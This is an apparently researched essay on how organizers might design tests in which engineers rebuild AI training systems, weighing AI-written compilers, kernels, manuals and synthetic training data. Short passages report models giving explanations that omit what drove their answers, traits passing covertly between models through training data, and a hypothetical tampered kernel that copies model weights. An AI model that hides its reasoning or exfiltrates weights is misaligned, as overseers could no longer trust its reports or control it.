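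The compiler researcher John Regehr tested the compiler with randomly generated programs and found 11 bugs that made it silently produce wrong code (Regehr, 2026). He had OpenAI's coding agent Codex repair each one. Two overnight runs of about 200,000 tests each, using different program generators, then found no more. With no failures in 200,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/200,000, or one in 67,000. That figure applies only to the kinds of programs those generators produce, which may be quite unlike training code.

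Suppose a rebuild team is writing a training program in C for an ordinary processor, using the compiler as it was before Regehr's repairs. One of the bugs affected division by a fixed number. The compiler used a shortcut that is valid for whole numbers up to 2,147,483,647, but sometimes applied it to numbers that could be twice as large. The team's program counts the words it has read and divides the count to decide which file to open next. It works for the first two billion words. Then it may start opening the wrong files, and the model's predictions get worse for no obvious reason.

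The team will probably suspect its own code first. If it has GCC, it can compile the same program with GCC and with the AI-written compiler, then compare the results. A difference suggests a compiler bug, although two correct compilers can also differ on badly written code whose meaning C leaves undefined. To find the file involved, the team can compile some files with GCC and the rest with the AI-written compiler, as Carlini did with Linux. If the program has 64 files and the fault is in one of them, halving the number of possible files each round will find it in six rounds.

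The engineers could then switch to GCC, or rewrite the division to avoid the faulty shortcut. Either would be a good result in a test of training skills, and the second would show that they had understood the problem. Repairing the compiler would be much harder. Carlini found that bug fixes and new features frequently broke things that had worked, even with Claude making the changes. Codex needed only a short failing program and two reference compilers for each repair, but using Codex would count as live AI help. Regehr didn't judge the quality of its repairs, writing that he didn't care to try to understand the compiler.

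If the team has no second compiler and fails at this point, the failure may show only that people who know about training can't repair 100,000 lines of unfamiliar compiler code, which was probably true of them before AI too. The organizers can make such a failure less likely by testing the tools beforehand, pinning their versions, and letting the team keep a second compiler. They could also supply Regehr's repaired copy, since Codex finished those repairs before the test.

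Better AI-written tools will fail less often, so the number of bugs isn't a lasting argument against using them. Regehr thinks his group never found such basic mistakes in GCC, but this compiler was an early experiment. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Paul Dix on a newer AI-written program of about a million lines, which runs on millions of developers' machines after a couple of months of refinement. But when a tool does fail, the team may still have nobody to ask about it.

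### Four possible limits on tools

Organizers may want to allow some AI-written tools but not others. A tool should be off-limits if it makes the decisions that the test is about. A rule against tools that contain the target system would work less well. It would stop a team from installing a finished training program under another name, but it would also exclude a numerical library that comes with an example training program, even if nobody on the team opened the example. Organizers can instead delete the example from an otherwise acceptable library. The rule might also let in a generator that turns a settings file into training code, because the generator contains no finished program.

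Requiring the team to be able to repair every tool it uses would deal directly with the compiler bug, but it would be far too strict. Outsiders can't repair Nvidia's closed compiler ptxas because they can't see its source code, and most teams couldn't repair GCC either. Engineers in 2015 couldn't have met this standard, so a team that fails it now hasn't necessarily come to depend on AI. A fairer requirement is that the team can recognize a faulty tool and work around it. The organizers could test this by secretly planting a fault in one tool.

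A third limit would allow an AI-written tool only if a human-made substitute exists, so that the team could manage without it. But the substitute may be too slow. Most of the work on a graphics processor happens in short routines called kernels, and AI agents now write and tune many of them. *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) describes a system in which agents rewrite kernels and engineers must approve every change. Together AI measured up to 3.7 times as much output per chip on one AMD processor. If human-made kernels were slower by that factor, a service that needs 100 chips with the tuned kernels would need 370 without them, so a company with only 100 chips couldn't restore its service using the substitute.

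The substitute rule can also exclude a harmless tool. Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, expects language models to write part of the compiler code for new chips. The first compiler for a new chip might then be AI-written and have no human-made equivalent, even if it is simple and several people understand it. Organizers of a recovery test should require a substitute that is fast enough for the service they want to restore, but a test of skill at writing training programs doesn't need one.

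A substitute may not stay human-made, either. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) tests three coding agents on small improvements to LLVM, which already accepts AI-written changes. A company relying on LLVM as its human-made alternative should keep an old copy. Keeping the layers separate also helps. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) quotes the developers of TVM, a compiler for AI models, who would keep a small, stable compiler between the agents and the hardware. They want agents to share tools instead of reinventing them, but such a compiler could also make it easier to replace an AI-written kernel with a slower handmade one.

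The last limit would allow a tool if something small and well understood can check its output. Heidari and Mohseni cite a precedent from mathematics, Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem, which relied on a computer to check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the checking program.

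The main job of an AI-written kernel, multiplying large tables of numbers, has an unusually simple check. Suppose a kernel multiplies tables A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns C. The multiplication takes about 2n³ arithmetic operations by the ordinary method. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check the answer with far less work:

1. Choose a random list r of n zeros and ones.
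2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Compare the two lists. If they differ, C is wrong.

Each check takes about 6n² operations. If a single number in C is wrong, the check catches the error when r has a 1 in the position for that number's column and misses it when r has a 0. Any wrong answer passes one check at most half the time, so it passes 20 separate checks at most about once in a million tries. When n is 4,096, all 20 checks together take only about 1.5% as many operations as the multiplication. An engineer could write the checker in a dozen lines. Real kernels round their results, so the checker has to allow small differences. It also can't detect a tampered kernel that returns the right numbers while copying the model's weights somewhere else.

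Compilers are harder to check. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, used machine-checked proofs to show that its optimizations preserve a program's meaning. *A Clever Way To Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes researchers who ran random tests on it for about six years of processor time without breaking it. The evidence of correctness is usually weaker for tools that combine compilers with language models. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) describes one that relies on tests. Its developers admit that the tests can miss errors, and they leave full verification to future work.

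The checking rule would exclude GCC and LLVM, because neither comes with a small checker for everything it produces. It could also allow a tool that does the whole job, such as a generator that writes a complete training program and a proof that the program meets its specification. Even with a perfect proof, the team would have shown only that it could run the generator. Somebody would also have to judge the specification, since a proof checker can't establish whether it describes a good way to train a model. The rule is therefore most useful to a company that distrusts its tools, and organizers could learn very little about skill from it.

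### Build tools that call a model

Some tools that look like compilers are live AI help. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a language model can take over the optimizing stage of the compiler for the Triton language. An engineer using such a system could type an ordinary build command, and a model would then write low-level code from the engineer's program. That meets the definition of live help because a model produces the output during the test in response to the team's work.

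Klaiber distinguishes between a language model compiling code itself, directing an ordinary compiler, and writing a compiler's code. He doubts that models will do much compiling themselves, because purpose-built algorithms do the same work with very little computation. He expects them to direct compilers instead, trying different settings and saving what they learn as hints for the next build. The important difference for a rebuild test is whether the model acts before or after the team learns its task.

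| What the model does | When | Tool-permitted version |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the compiler | Before the test | Allowed |
| Saves hints from earlier builds | Before the test | Allowed |
| Chooses settings for the team's build | During the test | Forbidden |
| Translates the team's code | During the test | Forbidden |
| Decides which short functions to inline, as a small trained model inside the compiler | During the test | Forbidden unless the organizers list an exception |

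The last row is hard to classify. As Klaiber points out, compilers have used small trained models for such decisions for years. Under a literal reading of the definition, these models give live help every time the team builds its program. The organizers can cover them with the same exception as other narrow optimizers. The exception shouldn't extend to a general-purpose model that chooses settings, because such a model could also diagnose a failed build or rewrite slow code.

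An engineer may not know that a build tool calls a model, so the organizers should check before the test. They can disconnect a machine from the network and build a sample program on it. If the tool depends on a remote model, the build will stop or fall back on ordinary methods, which is allowed. A tool can also use a language model stored on the local disk, so they should search for large weight files. During the test, the build machine should stay offline and start without any hints saved after the team learned its task.

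## The documentation-permitted version: AI-written comments, manuals and design documents allowed

In the documentation-permitted version of the rebuild test, the team may read anything a model wrote before the test but may not run AI-written software. A company might choose this version if it distrusts the programs its models wrote but has few manuals written by people. An error in a manual is also easier to stop than an error in a compiler, because it can affect the new system only if an engineer believes it.

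The organizers have to separate documents from code. Comments sit inside source files, so an engineer who opens an AI-written file for its comments can also read the code. A short script can extract the comments without the code. Manuals often contain sample programs, and a sample the team copies or retypes still counts as AI-written code. AI summaries in search results still count as live help.

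### How much each kind of document gives away

A training run can last for weeks, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to continue after a crash. A checkpoint loader reads the copy back in. Suppose the team has a folder of old checkpoints and must rebuild the loader.

If the only document describes what the loader does, the engineers know that training should continue after a restart as if it had never stopped, but they have to work out what that requires. The loader has to restore the weights, the program's place in the training text and, in most training programs, the running averages that help set the size of each adjustment to the weights. If the engineers forget the averages, the loader will seem to work, but the model's errors may jump after a restart.

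A user manual solves most of that puzzle, because it lists everything the loader returns. In their 1980s paper *A Rational Design Process*, Parnas and Clements recommend describing each part of a program in just enough detail for other programmers to use it. They add that whoever writes the part needs the same information, so a good user manual is already part of a plan for building the program.

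A design document adds the reasons for design choices. For example, the saving program might write a file named "complete" after all the others, and the loader might ignore any folder without one. The document might explain that this is because a crash halfway through a save once left a mixture of old and new weights. Engineers who haven't read this may discover the problem only when it happens to them, perhaps long after they have passed the test.

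Build instructions leave the engineer very little to work out. The steps might be to check for the "complete" file, open the index, read each table of weights in eight pieces and join the pieces side by side.

| Kind of document | What the team still has to do for the loader |
|---|---|
| What it does | Work out what to restore, design the loader, foresee failures, write the code |
| How to use it | Design the loader, foresee failures, write the code |
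| Why it was designed that way | Fill in the design and write the code, with the known failures in mind |
| How to build it | Translate the instructions into code |

Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, call a description equivalent to a piece of code if a language model can recreate the code from the description and the surrounding file. Their tool, Documentary, has a model describe a function and then write the function again from that description. If the new version differs from the original, the model revises the description and tries again.

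The tool produced equivalent descriptions for 127 of 238 Python functions (53.4%), as judged by running the functions' tests. A single attempt without revisions produced 81. The functions were short (a median of nine lines). The model was a small one from 2025 that cost less than a cent per function, so stronger models would presumably do better. The tool worked best when the description could be as long as the function itself. At that length, the description is roughly the program written in English, so a person who follows it is translating the program rather than designing it.

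To check whether a manual gives too much away, organizers could give it to a competent programmer who has never trained a model. If that person can build a checkpoint loader from the manual, it has supplied the knowledge that the test was supposed to measure. A current model wouldn't work for this check because it could probably write the loader without the manual. For a test of skill, it would be sensible to allow descriptions and user manuals, forbid build instructions, and check each design document for instructions presented as reasons for design choices.

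### A book that answers every question

Suppose that before the test, an AI writes a book that answers every question the team could ask, including follow-ups. The philosopher Ned Block imagined something similar in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation. He argued that the machine would not be intelligent, however well it talked. The book raises a different question, which is how much credit the team deserves if it uses the book to rebuild the system.

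Suppose one engineer asks a live model why training fails after a restart, asks a follow-up question and types in the fix. Another looks up the same two questions in an AI-written book, reads the same answers and types in the same fix. Both have contributed equally, so if the organizers don't credit the first engineer with the skill, they have no reason to credit the second. For the skill claim, stored answers can therefore replace live help completely, and banning the chatbot while allowing the book accomplishes nothing.

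The recovery claim is different because the book, like any guide on a local disk, remains available without AI. A team that needs the book to restore the service can therefore still do so during an AI outage. This doesn't hold in an emergency where the company has stopped trusting the models, because one of them wrote the book.

A book with 10,000 questions and 200 words on each could cover most of what people ask about a known system. It would have two million words, which fits easily on a laptop. It can be this short because most answers don't depend on the whole conversation. A book with a separate answer for every possible conversation would be too big to store. If an engineer might ask any of 100 sensible questions at each step, a ten-question conversation could go 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, different ways. At about 600 bytes each, the final answers alone would fill three billion 20-terabyte disks.

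The only answers the book can't contain are those about code the team hasn't written yet. It can list the usual reasons for a jump in errors after a restart, but it can't point out that this team's loader reads the averages in the wrong order. A realistic book can therefore replace live help in understanding the target, but much less of the help in finding the team's own mistakes. The documentation-permitted version differs in this way from a test with a chatbot, though the difference shrinks as the documents cover more failures.

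Another objection is that finding the right page takes skill. Picking one answer out of 10,000 takes about 14 yes-or-no decisions, and the engineer has to understand the problem well enough to make them. A document can also be too long to be useful. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that put all the guidance for its coding agents into one large file. The file left the agents less room for the task and quickly filled with outdated rules, so the team replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that pointed to other documents.

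Good organization weakens this objection, however, because a good index, like a search engine's ranking, can do part of the diagnosis. *Restructure This* (2026) compared two groups of seven newcomers, each of whom did three onboarding tasks for a software project. One group used documents that an AI tool had restructured into a guided, visual sequence, and completed 20 of 21 tasks. The other had ordinary documents and chose to use ChatGPT as well, and completed 13 of 21. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that well-arranged text can help more than a live chatbot.

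The last objection is that the book's author can't foresee everything. A new driver may change how the chips report errors, or somebody may move the files. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested coding agents with outdated instructions. The agents usually worked around the problem within a few steps and finished the repair, but they generally left the wrong instruction uncorrected. Lopopolo's team has another agent search for outdated documents and propose corrections. That agent would also be unavailable in a long outage, so the book would become less reliable each time the staff changed the system but didn't update the book by hand.

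### What a second team missed in the manual

The thought experiment assumes that an engineer who reads the right answer can use it. The computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that documents could pass on the most important knowledge about a program. His *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes one group that had written a good compiler and another that wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group received the full source code with notes, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the original programmers.

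When the second group proposed ways to add the new features, the original programmers found that several major proposals ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Those proposals would have added patches that destroyed the design's simplicity. The original programmers saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives, and with their advice the second group finished its compiler. Other programmers later took it over without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

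Naur concluded that programmers who know a program well have a "theory" of it, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. They can explain why each part is as it is and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He argued that nobody can reduce that sense of resemblance to written rules, and that reviving a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible."

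This is less of a problem for a rebuild test than it sounds, because Naur also wrote that a revived theory might differ from the original. He seems to have ruled out recovering the same theory, not forming a workable one. He advised a new team to discard the old program and solve the problem from scratch, which he thought more likely to succeed and no more expensive. A rebuild test involves much the same task, so the organizers should judge the new loader by whether it restores checkpoints correctly, even if its design differs from the old one's.

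The sociologist Harry Collins reported a similar problem with equipment in "The TEA Set" (1974), a study of laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found none that had succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. This was partly because some scientists held back details from rivals, and partly because the people with working lasers didn't always know which details mattered. Collins later described a builder whose trouble came from the length of the wires to a capacitor, which an ordinary circuit diagram doesn't show.

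Neither author was writing about documents that a machine can produce at any length, and the two cases apply differently to AI-written documents. More text would not obviously have helped Naur's second group, because the documentation already contained the facts and the programmers failed to see that they applied. A model could, however, write out hundreds of possible extensions and show where each belongs in the design. That would replace some of the original programmers' advice without reducing it to rules, although an extension unlike any of the examples would still require judgment.

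Lopopolo's account gives some evidence against Naur's strongest claim. By early 2026, OpenAI's agents had made about 1,500 changes to a product while relying on written records in its repository (the shared store of code and documents). But people chose the tasks and gave feedback, and the agents had far more practice at reading unfamiliar code than most engineers have. The agents also copied poor patterns from existing code, and at first the team spent every Friday cleaning up after them. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years, the timescale over which Naur's compiler decayed.

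Collins's result applies less to software than to hardware. A program's source code determines nearly everything the program does, so a model that reads all of it misses little, whereas a circuit diagram leaves out most of what is true of a laser. For a team rebuilding a training system, the equivalent of Collins's wire might be a loose network cable that slows down one chip in a thousand. A model can describe such a fault only if somebody has noticed and recorded it, so even a long manual may omit it.

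### Experiments with AI-written comments and manuals

*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025), which covers 31 papers, reports that AI models can write documentation as good as or better than people's, with occasional inaccuracies. Much of the favorable evidence, however, is about what readers like. In a pilot study for *CodeWiki* (2025), a system that documents whole codebases, assessors preferred its output to a rival AI system's in seven of nine comparisons, but nobody tested what they had understood.

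Eghbali and colleagues came closer to measuring usefulness by asking 11 people to make small changes to six unfamiliar Python functions, three with the original documentation and three with Documentary's. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the AI-written descriptions more helpful for understanding the code (3.76 against 2.58) and for changing it (2.85 against 2.15). Participants took an average of 6.48 minutes per task with either kind. The researchers don't report how many changes were correct, so the participants may have preferred the longer descriptions without doing better work.

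*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured how accurately 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that check a function's result. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an assertion, and had to decide whether the assertion was correct. Some assertions also came with an AI-written comment explaining them.

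The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Comments did not help significantly, even when they described the assertion exactly. Comments that left something out were the most harmful. For example, one assertion required a list to be sorted and free of duplicates, but the incomplete comment mentioned only the sorting. Programmers judged 54% of assertions correctly with incomplete comments and 63% with no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but they were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones, and significantly more confident than with none. The programmers' experience made no detectable difference.

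The researchers deliberately chose flawed comments written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models. The experiment therefore shows how poorly people notice wrong comments, but not how often a current model's comments are wrong. The higher confidence fits earlier work, cited in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), which suggested that comments make code seem more readable whatever their quality.

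A description can also pass a test and still contain a serious error. One of Documentary's descriptions covers code that decides which other websites may make requests to a server. It correctly states that the list of permitted sites is empty by default, which helped a model predict the code's output. But it wrongly adds that an empty list allows all sites. In the web framework the code uses, allowing every site requires an asterisk. An engineer who believed the description could misconfigure the server. Across the experiment, about a third of the descriptions the tool had marked equivalent failed when the researchers ran the tests.

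Unlike the programmers in the assertion experiment, a rebuild team can run what it builds. If a manual gives the wrong order for the numbers in a checkpoint file, the restored model will produce nonsense and the engineers will know something is wrong. Errors that cause no visible failure, such as leaving the running averages out of a manual, are more dangerous. As with tools, the organizers could plant one error of each kind and see which the team catches.

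Existing staff may also understand the system less well than if they had written it themselves. In an experiment reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short Java method by hand and produced another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. The experiment tested code, not manuals, but it suggests that people who had a model write a component may need its documentation more than if they had written the component themselves.

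None of these experiments asked people to rebuild a component from its documentation alone. An organizer could run such an experiment by giving one team AI-written manuals and another team manuals from an archive with a cut-off date, then having both rebuild the same component. The component would have to be old enough for the archive to cover it.

### Reasons written after the fact

Explanations of why somebody designed a part a certain way are harder to check than descriptions of what it does. A model can read the checkpoint loader's code and see that it ignores folders without a "complete" file, but the code doesn't record the crash that led someone to add the rule. *Lore* (2026) calls this missing information the "Decision Shadow". A commit preserves the change but not the alternatives its author rejected or the reasons for rejecting them.

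Sometimes the reasons for a code change are recorded elsewhere. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied 63 commits from five Java projects and found the reasons scattered among bug reports, discussions and comments. The message for one commit to OkHttp, a networking library, was only "Dropping ALPN support." The explanation was in a code comment and two bug reports, which described a fault in Android that crashed programs using ALPN. The researchers' AI tool found 93% of the sentences that gave goals, needs or alternatives, but only 51% of the sentences it picked out did so. Twelve programmers found its summaries useful.

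When no record exists of the reasons for a design, a model can only propose plausible ones. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li et al., 2025) gave five models 100 real design problems and compared their reasons with those stated by human experts. The models reproduced between 63% and 72% of the experts' reasons, but only about 27% of the reasons they gave matched an expert's. The researchers judged most of the others helpful and very few misleading. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may match the experts more often. But a better model's guesses will also be more convincing, and a reader still can't tell which reasons influenced the design.

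Parnas and Clements would have accepted some invented histories. They thought that no real project proceeds rationally, but recommended writing the documents as though it had. When a later change overturns part of the design, they would rewrite the documents as if the change had been there from the start. They argue that a maintainer needs an orderly justification of the design, not an account of how it was found. For example, if the "complete" file does protect against half-finished saves, it hardly matters that the engineer who added it was copying a habit from an old job.

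That defense works only if the reason is sound. Suppose a model guesses that the "complete" file is there for speed, because the loader can check one small file instead of opening hundreds. The guess is plausible and may even be true, but a rebuild team with fast disks might then leave the file out, and the loader would work until a crash interrupted a save. Parnas and Clements also assumed that the designers would write the documents and would know which explanations were false, but a model that reads the code years later lacks that information.

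In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) recommends recording the reasons for a decision when people make it, because recovering them later can be impossible. She warns that having AI generate the documentation "substitutes the appearance of understanding for the real thing." Organizers of a rebuild test could have each design reason marked as recorded at the time, recovered from a named source, or inferred from the code. The team could then treat an inferred reason as a suggestion to test. To test the reason for the "complete" file, for example, the engineers could interrupt a save on purpose and see what happens without the file.

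If an agent wrote the code, even a record made at the time may be unreliable. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023) that a model's explanation can leave out something that strongly influenced its answer. In one experiment, they arranged sample questions so that the correct choice was always "A." The models then favored "A" on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. An agent's log is still useful as a list of the options it considered, but engineers can't assume that it gives the true cause of the choice.

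### OpenAI's repository and StrongDM's specifications

Two companies have described projects in which agents write all the code, but the projects differ in what people could read if the agents were gone.

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI started with an empty repository in August 2025 and allowed no handwritten code. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and hundreds of people inside the company had used the product. Codex wrote the program, its documentation and its design history. The repository has folders for design documents, product specifications and plans, and the plans for complex work include decision logs. People could review changes but didn't have to.

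For a rebuild of that product, the rule on documents would determine almost everything the team has to work from. If the team may read AI-written documents, it has specifications, a design overview and many reasons recorded during the work. If not, it can use nothing in the repository and would have to rely on the engineers' memories and any prompts they had saved. The documents may also be awkward for people to use, since the team organized the repository mainly for Codex. O'Brien (2026), in *Who is scientific code for?*, observed scientists handling a similar problem by marking which parts of agent-written code are for people and which are for agents. They invent their own marks and don't explain them, so an outsider may not know where to begin.

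StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, has a team that forbids people to write or review code. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) reports that the team instead directs coding agents with specifications and scenarios. A scenario describes how a customer would use the product from start to finish, and the team often hides scenarios from the coding agents. Agents also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, essentially from those services' public documentation. Good documentation of what a service does was therefore enough for an agent, at least, to build a usable copy.

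At StrongDM, people design the specifications before the code exists, while at OpenAI the agents wrote the documents too. If people wrote StrongDM's specifications themselves, a team could read them even under the strict version. The specifications would record what the company wanted but not why an agent chose a particular method, and perhaps nobody has ever read the resulting code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* warns that when such software fails, nobody may know why or how to repair it. A company with working agents could have them rewrite the faulty part from its specification. Without agents, people would have to rewrite it, and StrongDM's rules give them no practice at this.

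StrongDM has published something close to a ready-made rebuild exercise. The repository for Attractor, its own coding agent, contains no code, only three files of detailed specifications and instructions to give them to a coding agent. A group of engineers could write Attractor from those files by hand. Attractor needs a language model to do anything useful, so they would have to connect one to test the finished program, without letting it help them write the code. Judging scenarios would cause a similar difficulty, because StrongDM uses a model to estimate how often the software would satisfy a user. In a test of skill, the organizers could wait to run that model until the engineers had finished, but in a real outage, people would have to go through the scenarios themselves.

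## When the training recipe itself calls for an AI model

Engineers can write all of Attractor before they need a language model to test it. To train a modern language model, they usually need another model much earlier, because the recipe uses one for steps such as scoring half a million web pages or writing practice problems. Even engineers who never ask a chatbot for advice can't carry out those steps as written without a model.

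The rules on tools and documents don't settle whether the team may use a model to produce scores and practice problems for training. This output is text, like a document, but the team reads almost none of it, and it shapes the finished model much as a compiler shapes a program. The organizers therefore need a separate rule for models that the training recipe calls for.

### Filtering, writing, ranking and grading

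Most training text comes from the web, and much of the web is poor training material. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes an influential way to select the better pages:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an existing language model, scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality.
2. The researchers trained a much smaller model to predict those scores.
3. The small model scored the whole collection of 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of a word), and the researchers kept 1.3 trillion.

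They called the result FineWeb-Edu. The small model saves a lot of money. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that having a commercial model label all of FineWeb-Edu would cost about $46 million.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes DCLM, a project whose filter needed no scores. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell examples of good text from ordinary web pages, then kept the pages most like the good examples. Some of those examples were popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The rest came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). AI-written text therefore influenced the choice of every page, although no language model had processed the pages.

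Models also write training text. In rephrasing, a model turns a web page into something more useful, such as questions and answers. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model solves problems and the new model learns to imitate its solutions.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. People used to choose the better answer, but now a model often does. Researchers can also skip the comparison by taking one answer from a strong model and the other from a weak one.

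In reinforcement learning, the new model attempts a problem several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. An ordinary program can grade math by comparing the model's answer with the correct one, or code by running tests. For open-ended requests, such as advice, the grader is usually another model.

None of this gives an engineer guidance. A chatbot that diagnoses a crash does the thinking that the test is supposed to measure, whereas a model that scores 460,000 pages does work that would take a person more than four working years at one page a minute. The engineer's skill lies in writing the scoring instructions and noticing when the scores go wrong. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its models, describes how the developers found, after training had started, that their filters were giving high scores to translated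 advertisements and small talk.

However, the literal definition of live AI help covers a model that scores the team's pages during the rebuild, because its output depends on the team's work. An exception is reasonable if the output goes into a training file and not to a person. But a team that is allowed to send a model 460,000 requests could include one about its own crashing program. The organizers can prevent this by approving the wording of the requests beforehand, logging every request, and letting engineers read only a random sample of the replies.

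### How much training data models now make

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in enough detail to trace most of the ingredients. The main training stage used 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages. The filter that ranked those pages was trained on DCLM's examples and two collections of chatbot conversations. Another 14% of the tokens came from academic PDFs, which an AI system had converted to plain text.

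A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens followed, with about 57.5 billion from sources marked as synthetic. That figure includes 5 billion from Flan, which mostly recasts older datasets using human-written templates. Synthetic text therefore made up little more than 1% of the base model's training data. Yet during the short stage, the smaller, 7-billion-weight version's average math score rose from 23.5 to 59.8, and its code score from 19.8 to 31.9. The stage also included carefully selected web pages and code, so the synthetic text was probably not the only cause.

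The developers then trained a reasoning version on about 2.3 million worked examples. Two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote much of the reasoning in these examples. The developers also used 200,000 preference pairs, in which a large Qwen model wrote the better answer and a small one wrote the worse answer. During reinforcement learning, ordinary programs checked math and code, while the large Qwen model graded chat. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a team member, describes the team's main recipes as "distilled from a variety of leading, open and closed, language models".

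Other recipes use much more AI-written text. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA had a Qwen model rephrase web pages into 2.1 trillion new tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its developers generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, though the model may not have trained on all of them. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists synthetic code datasets that supplied at least 1.2 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or about 5% of the total.

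The extreme case is SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that AI models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that a small model trained only on SYNTH came within five points of a similar-sized Qwen model on multiple-choice tests. It also reports that many leading laboratories make similar datasets but don't publish them, so outsiders can't tell how much the strongest models depend on AI-written text.

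When developers publish their training data, its origin can be easier to trace than the origin of code. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists every training dataset for download, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similarly open release. Licenses also give companies a reason to keep records. *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that anyone who distributes a model trained on one NVIDIA dataset must follow the license terms of Qwen and DeepSeek, whose models helped write the data. But these records usually identify only the models that helped write the data, not the models used to make those models. Ettinger and colleagues also used GPT-4.1, and nobody outside OpenAI can trace which models helped make it.

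### Three rules for model ingredients

Organizers could forbid all models as ingredients, allow any existing model, or allow only models that the team has itself rebuilt.

Only the no-model rule fits a claim that AI played no part in making the training data. Taken literally, it forbids even the small classifier that Olmo 3's developers used to detect a page's language. The team would have to select pages with handwritten rules, such as discarding pages that are very short or full of symbols. It would also need text from before a cut-off date, because the recent web contains so much AI writing.

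*Introducing talkie* presents a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers taught it to follow instructions with examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But they also used a modern model as a judge, and Willison quotes their admission that this "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". An earlier version spoke in listicles after reinforcement learning. A grader can therefore influence a model without writing any of its training text.

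The any-model rule lets the team follow current recipes, so it suits a test of whether engineers can do the job as it exists today. It needs an exception that bars the target model from being the teacher. Otherwise the team could have the target model answer two million questions and train a new model to imitate it. That would show the engineers could run a training program, but the new model's abilities would have come from the system they were supposed to rebuild.

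For a recovery test, the any-model rule is reasonable if the emergency is an outage and the weights are on a local disk. But a company that has stopped trusting its models can't safely use them as teachers, even if it reads everything they write. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed why in "Subliminal Learning" (2025). They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect generally appeared only when both models had started from the same base model, so an unrelated company's model would be a safer teacher.

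Under the rebuilt-model rule, the team may use only models that it trained under the same rule. It starts with text and labels produced by people, and can then use the models it trains to help build later ones.

| Step | Olmo 3 | No-model rule | Rebuilt-model rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting web pages | Classifier trained partly on AI-written examples | Handwritten rules | Classifier trained on people's ratings, later on a rebuilt model's |
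| Practice problems | Mostly written or rewritten by models | Textbooks and old exams | The same, later rewritten by a rebuilt model |
| Preference pairs | One strong and one weak model | People rank answers | People rank answers, later a rebuilt model |
| Grading math and code | Ordinary programs | Ordinary programs | Ordinary programs |
| Grading chat | Qwen model | People | Model trained on people's rankings |

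### Building one model to help build the next

Under the rebuilt-model rule, a model (A) can help train its successor (B), much as a compiler can compile its own successor.

1. The team collects text from before the cut-off date and removes obvious junk with handwritten rules.
2. People rate a sample of pages. The team trains a small classifier on the ratings and uses it to filter the rest.
3. The team trains A on the filtered text.
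4. People write good answers to sample requests and rank several of A's answers to others. The team uses both to improve A and to train a grader.
5. A scores a larger sample of pages, and the team trains a better filter on those scores.
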